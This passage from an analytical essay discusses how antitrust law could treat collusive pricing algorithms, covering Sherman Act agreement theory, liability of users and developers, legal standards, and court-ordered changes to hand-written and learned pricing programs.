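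A new statute could define the prohibited algorithms in advance. It could follow the form of California's law and ban the use or distribution of any pricing algorithm that fails a dynamic test, which would measure how much of a rival's gain from a price cut the algorithm takes away. The statute would then not require proof of intent or agreement.

### Could an algorithm count as an agreement?

Sethi argues that the United States does not need a new statute, because courts can treat collusive algorithms as agreements under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Sethi reasons that tacit collusion already involves joint action, because when one firm raises its price and another follows, they have in effect made and accepted an offer. On this view, courts tolerate tacit collusion only because banning it would do more harm than good. Courts cannot reliably distinguish tacit collusion from competition (the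 problem of proof), and they cannot order firms to stop without controlling prices or hiding them from customers (the problem of remedy).

Courts have been stricter where firms coordinated through a practice they could easily have avoided. In the early 1990s, US airlines filed planned fare increases with a shared clearing house, using codes that rivals could interpret but passengers could not. If rivals did not match an increase, the airline postponed it. The Department of Justice objected that passengers could not yet buy tickets at these fares, so the announcements mainly helped the airlines coordinate. A 1994 settlement ended the coded messages and most advance announcements.

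Sethi calls coordination of this kind a "tacit agreement" and would put collusive algorithms in the same category. An expert can read a hand-written pricing rule or test a learned one, which makes collusion easier to prove. It is also easier to remedy, because a court can order the firm to remove the rule.

The comparison with the airlines is imperfect because passengers could not buy at the fares the airlines announced, while customers can buy at the low prices an algorithm charges to punish a rival. Those prices hurt consumers only if the threat of them keeps prices higher the rest of the time. A court would need evidence of that longer-term effect before condemning a firm for lowering its price.

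Sethi also assumes that the features of an algorithm that help firms collude are "entirely separate" from those that make it efficient. For hand-written rules, Sethi would have experts check whether the algorithm makes a firm's price depend on its rival's behaviour. This test uses perfect competition as its standard, where each firm takes the market price as given. But a competing firm's best response also depends on its rival's price, so competing firms would fail the test unless it measured the size of the reaction.

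Recent case law also makes this route difficult. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court considered hotels that had independently bought licences for the same pricing software. By Sethi's account, the court treated their decisions as parallel conduct, which section 1 does not cover, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. If sharing a vendor is not enough to show an agreement, showing one between firms that use separate programs will be even harder. Sethi thinks the appeals court was wrong, but lower courts in its region have to follow the ruling.

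### Would a ban deter useful software?

In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the FTC, proposed replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" in any argument about pricing software. By that test, a program may watch rivals and adjust prices if a person may do the same. Critics have similarly compared pricing software to petrol station owners who use binoculars to read each other's signs. RealPage has argued in court that New York's law could apply to someone who sets rents using Microsoft Excel.

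Sethi replies that binoculars only help a firm see prices, while an algorithm contains a rule for responding to them. This answers the binoculars comparison well, but it works less well for Bob, who also has a rule. A better reply, based on Harrington's account, is that the law tolerates Bob's rule because nobody can test what he would do after a price cut. The law would then treat Bob and the algorithm differently because of what courts can find out about each.

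A ban could still discourage useful software, because a competing firm may also have good reasons to follow its rivals' prices. California dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, and the law firm Morgan Lewis took this as a sign that lawmakers feared discouraging innovation. A ban on reactions to rivals' prices could discourage more firms than a ban on using nonpublic data, since almost any seller can see its rivals' public prices. A small shop might give up automatic pricing if it could not afford the tests.

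How much this matters depends on what a court must find before it rules an algorithm illegal. Harrington prefers a per se rule, while Sethi proposes a "quick look", a shortened version of the rule of reason.

| Standard | What the agency must show | What the firm may argue |
|---|---|---|
| Per se | the algorithm has the prohibited property | the algorithm does not have it |
| Quick look | the algorithm has the prohibited property | the property makes its pricing more efficient |
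| Full rule of reason | the algorithm harmed competition | the benefits outweigh the harm |

Under a quick look, the agency can answer the firm's defence by showing that a less harmful design would bring the same benefit. For example, a small petrol station might copy a large chain's prices because it has no good data on wholesale costs. The station would violate a per se rule against copying. Under a quick look, it could explain why it copies, and the agency would have to show that the station could get cost data another way at a reasonable price.

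The full rule of reason protects competing firms best, but it might leave the law with little effect. Sethi cites a 2009 survey in which 97% of rule-of-reason cases failed at the first step, where the plaintiff must show harm to competition. The agency would also have to estimate what prices would have been without the algorithm, which requires cost and demand data it often lacks.

A quick look seems better than a per se rule while the prohibited property remains hard to define. A per se rule would automatically condemn any algorithm that the definition covered by mistake. American courts have also been reluctant to apply per se rules to new business practices, and Sethi reports that district courts declined to do so in cases involving RealPage, Cendyn and MultiPlan, whose software calculates payments for health insurers.

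### Who should be liable?

The user of a pricing algorithm sets the price and keeps the profit, so it is the obvious defendant. If users weren't liable, a firm could keep the gains from collusion by buying its software from someone else. But a shop that buys a repricing tool may not be able to change how the tool learns, whereas the developer can change it for every customer at once.

Anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm can be liable under California's law. The CMA likewise warns pricing consultants that they could be responsible if they base recommendations to rival businesses on confidential information from each. In May 2026, according to Bristows, the Danish competition authority formally warned the provider of an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. In one example, the assistant suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they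 charged less than the local average.

Dividing responsibility is harder for a learned policy, because the developer may not know what the program will learn in a customer's market. Den Boer and colleagues found that how quickly programs stop experimenting can determine whether they learn to punish. If the developer fixes that speed, it should be responsible for the result. If the customer chose the setting, or trained the program against a copy of its rival's, the customer is more responsible. A legislature could require developers to test their programs in standard simulated markets before selling them, and users to test the learned policy periodically.

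Penalties could also depend on what each party knew. In the British case of the two poster sellers, the managing director of one firm had agreed not to undercut a competitor. According to the CMA's *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024), the authority fined the firm and had him disqualified from running a company for five years. Disqualifying a manager who did not know that her program was retaliating would be much harder to justify. For a first offence without intent, an order to change the program and give up the extra profit would be more proportionate.

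### What would a court order the firm to change?

If a person wrote the retaliating rule, the firm can delete it. The FTC alleges that Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, which suggests a firm can remove such a rule without shutting down the rest of its pricing system. The FTC has required Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms it built from data it illegally collected from Facebook users.

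A court could also limit how strongly the algorithm reacts. In the example market, suppose two firms charge 1 and earn 0.5 each because one of them uses an algorithm that copies the other's last price. The rival cannot gain from a lasting price cut, since the algorithm will match it in full. If a court orders the firm to match at most a quarter of any cut, the rival can lower its price to 0.786 and earn 0.540 per period once the algorithm's price settles at 0.946. The order removes the threat without setting either firm's price, which answers much of Breyer's objection in *Clamp-All*.

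But the firm under the order would now earn only 0.423. It could earn 0.485 by lowering its price to 0.696, and the court should allow this because consumers would benefit. The order would therefore have to distinguish a lasting price cut from a temporary one that punishes the rival. A monitor could check whether the firm raised its price again as soon as the rival did.

A court cannot remove the rule so easily from a learned policy, and a firm that retrains its program may get the same behaviour again. Sethi suggests two changes to the training. The first is to remove rivals' past prices from the program's inputs while letting it respond to "current or recent prices". That exception could undo the remedy, because Calvano and colleagues' programs needed only the previous period's prices to learn to respond to price cuts with low prices. Removing those prices too would prevent ordinary competitive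 reactions.

The second suggestion is to reduce the program's reward whenever its strategy resembles a reward-punishment scheme. This is difficult in Q-learning, which rewards one price in one situation at a time. If the designer subtracted a penalty whenever the program charged the low price after its rival did, a program that always charges the low price would be penalised too, even though it is competing. To penalise only retaliation, the designer would have to pause the training regularly, test the whole policy and base the penalty on the result.

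An order could instead let the firm choose how to train its program, but require the finished program to pass a specified test before it sets any prices. The firm would repeat the test after each significant update and keep a copy of every version for the agency. This approach would work for both hand-written and learned algorithms, and the firm could keep using its rivals' prices to estimate demand. The firm would have to test the program against the prices its actual competitors charge, since a learned algorithm can behave quite differently with an unfamiliar competitor.
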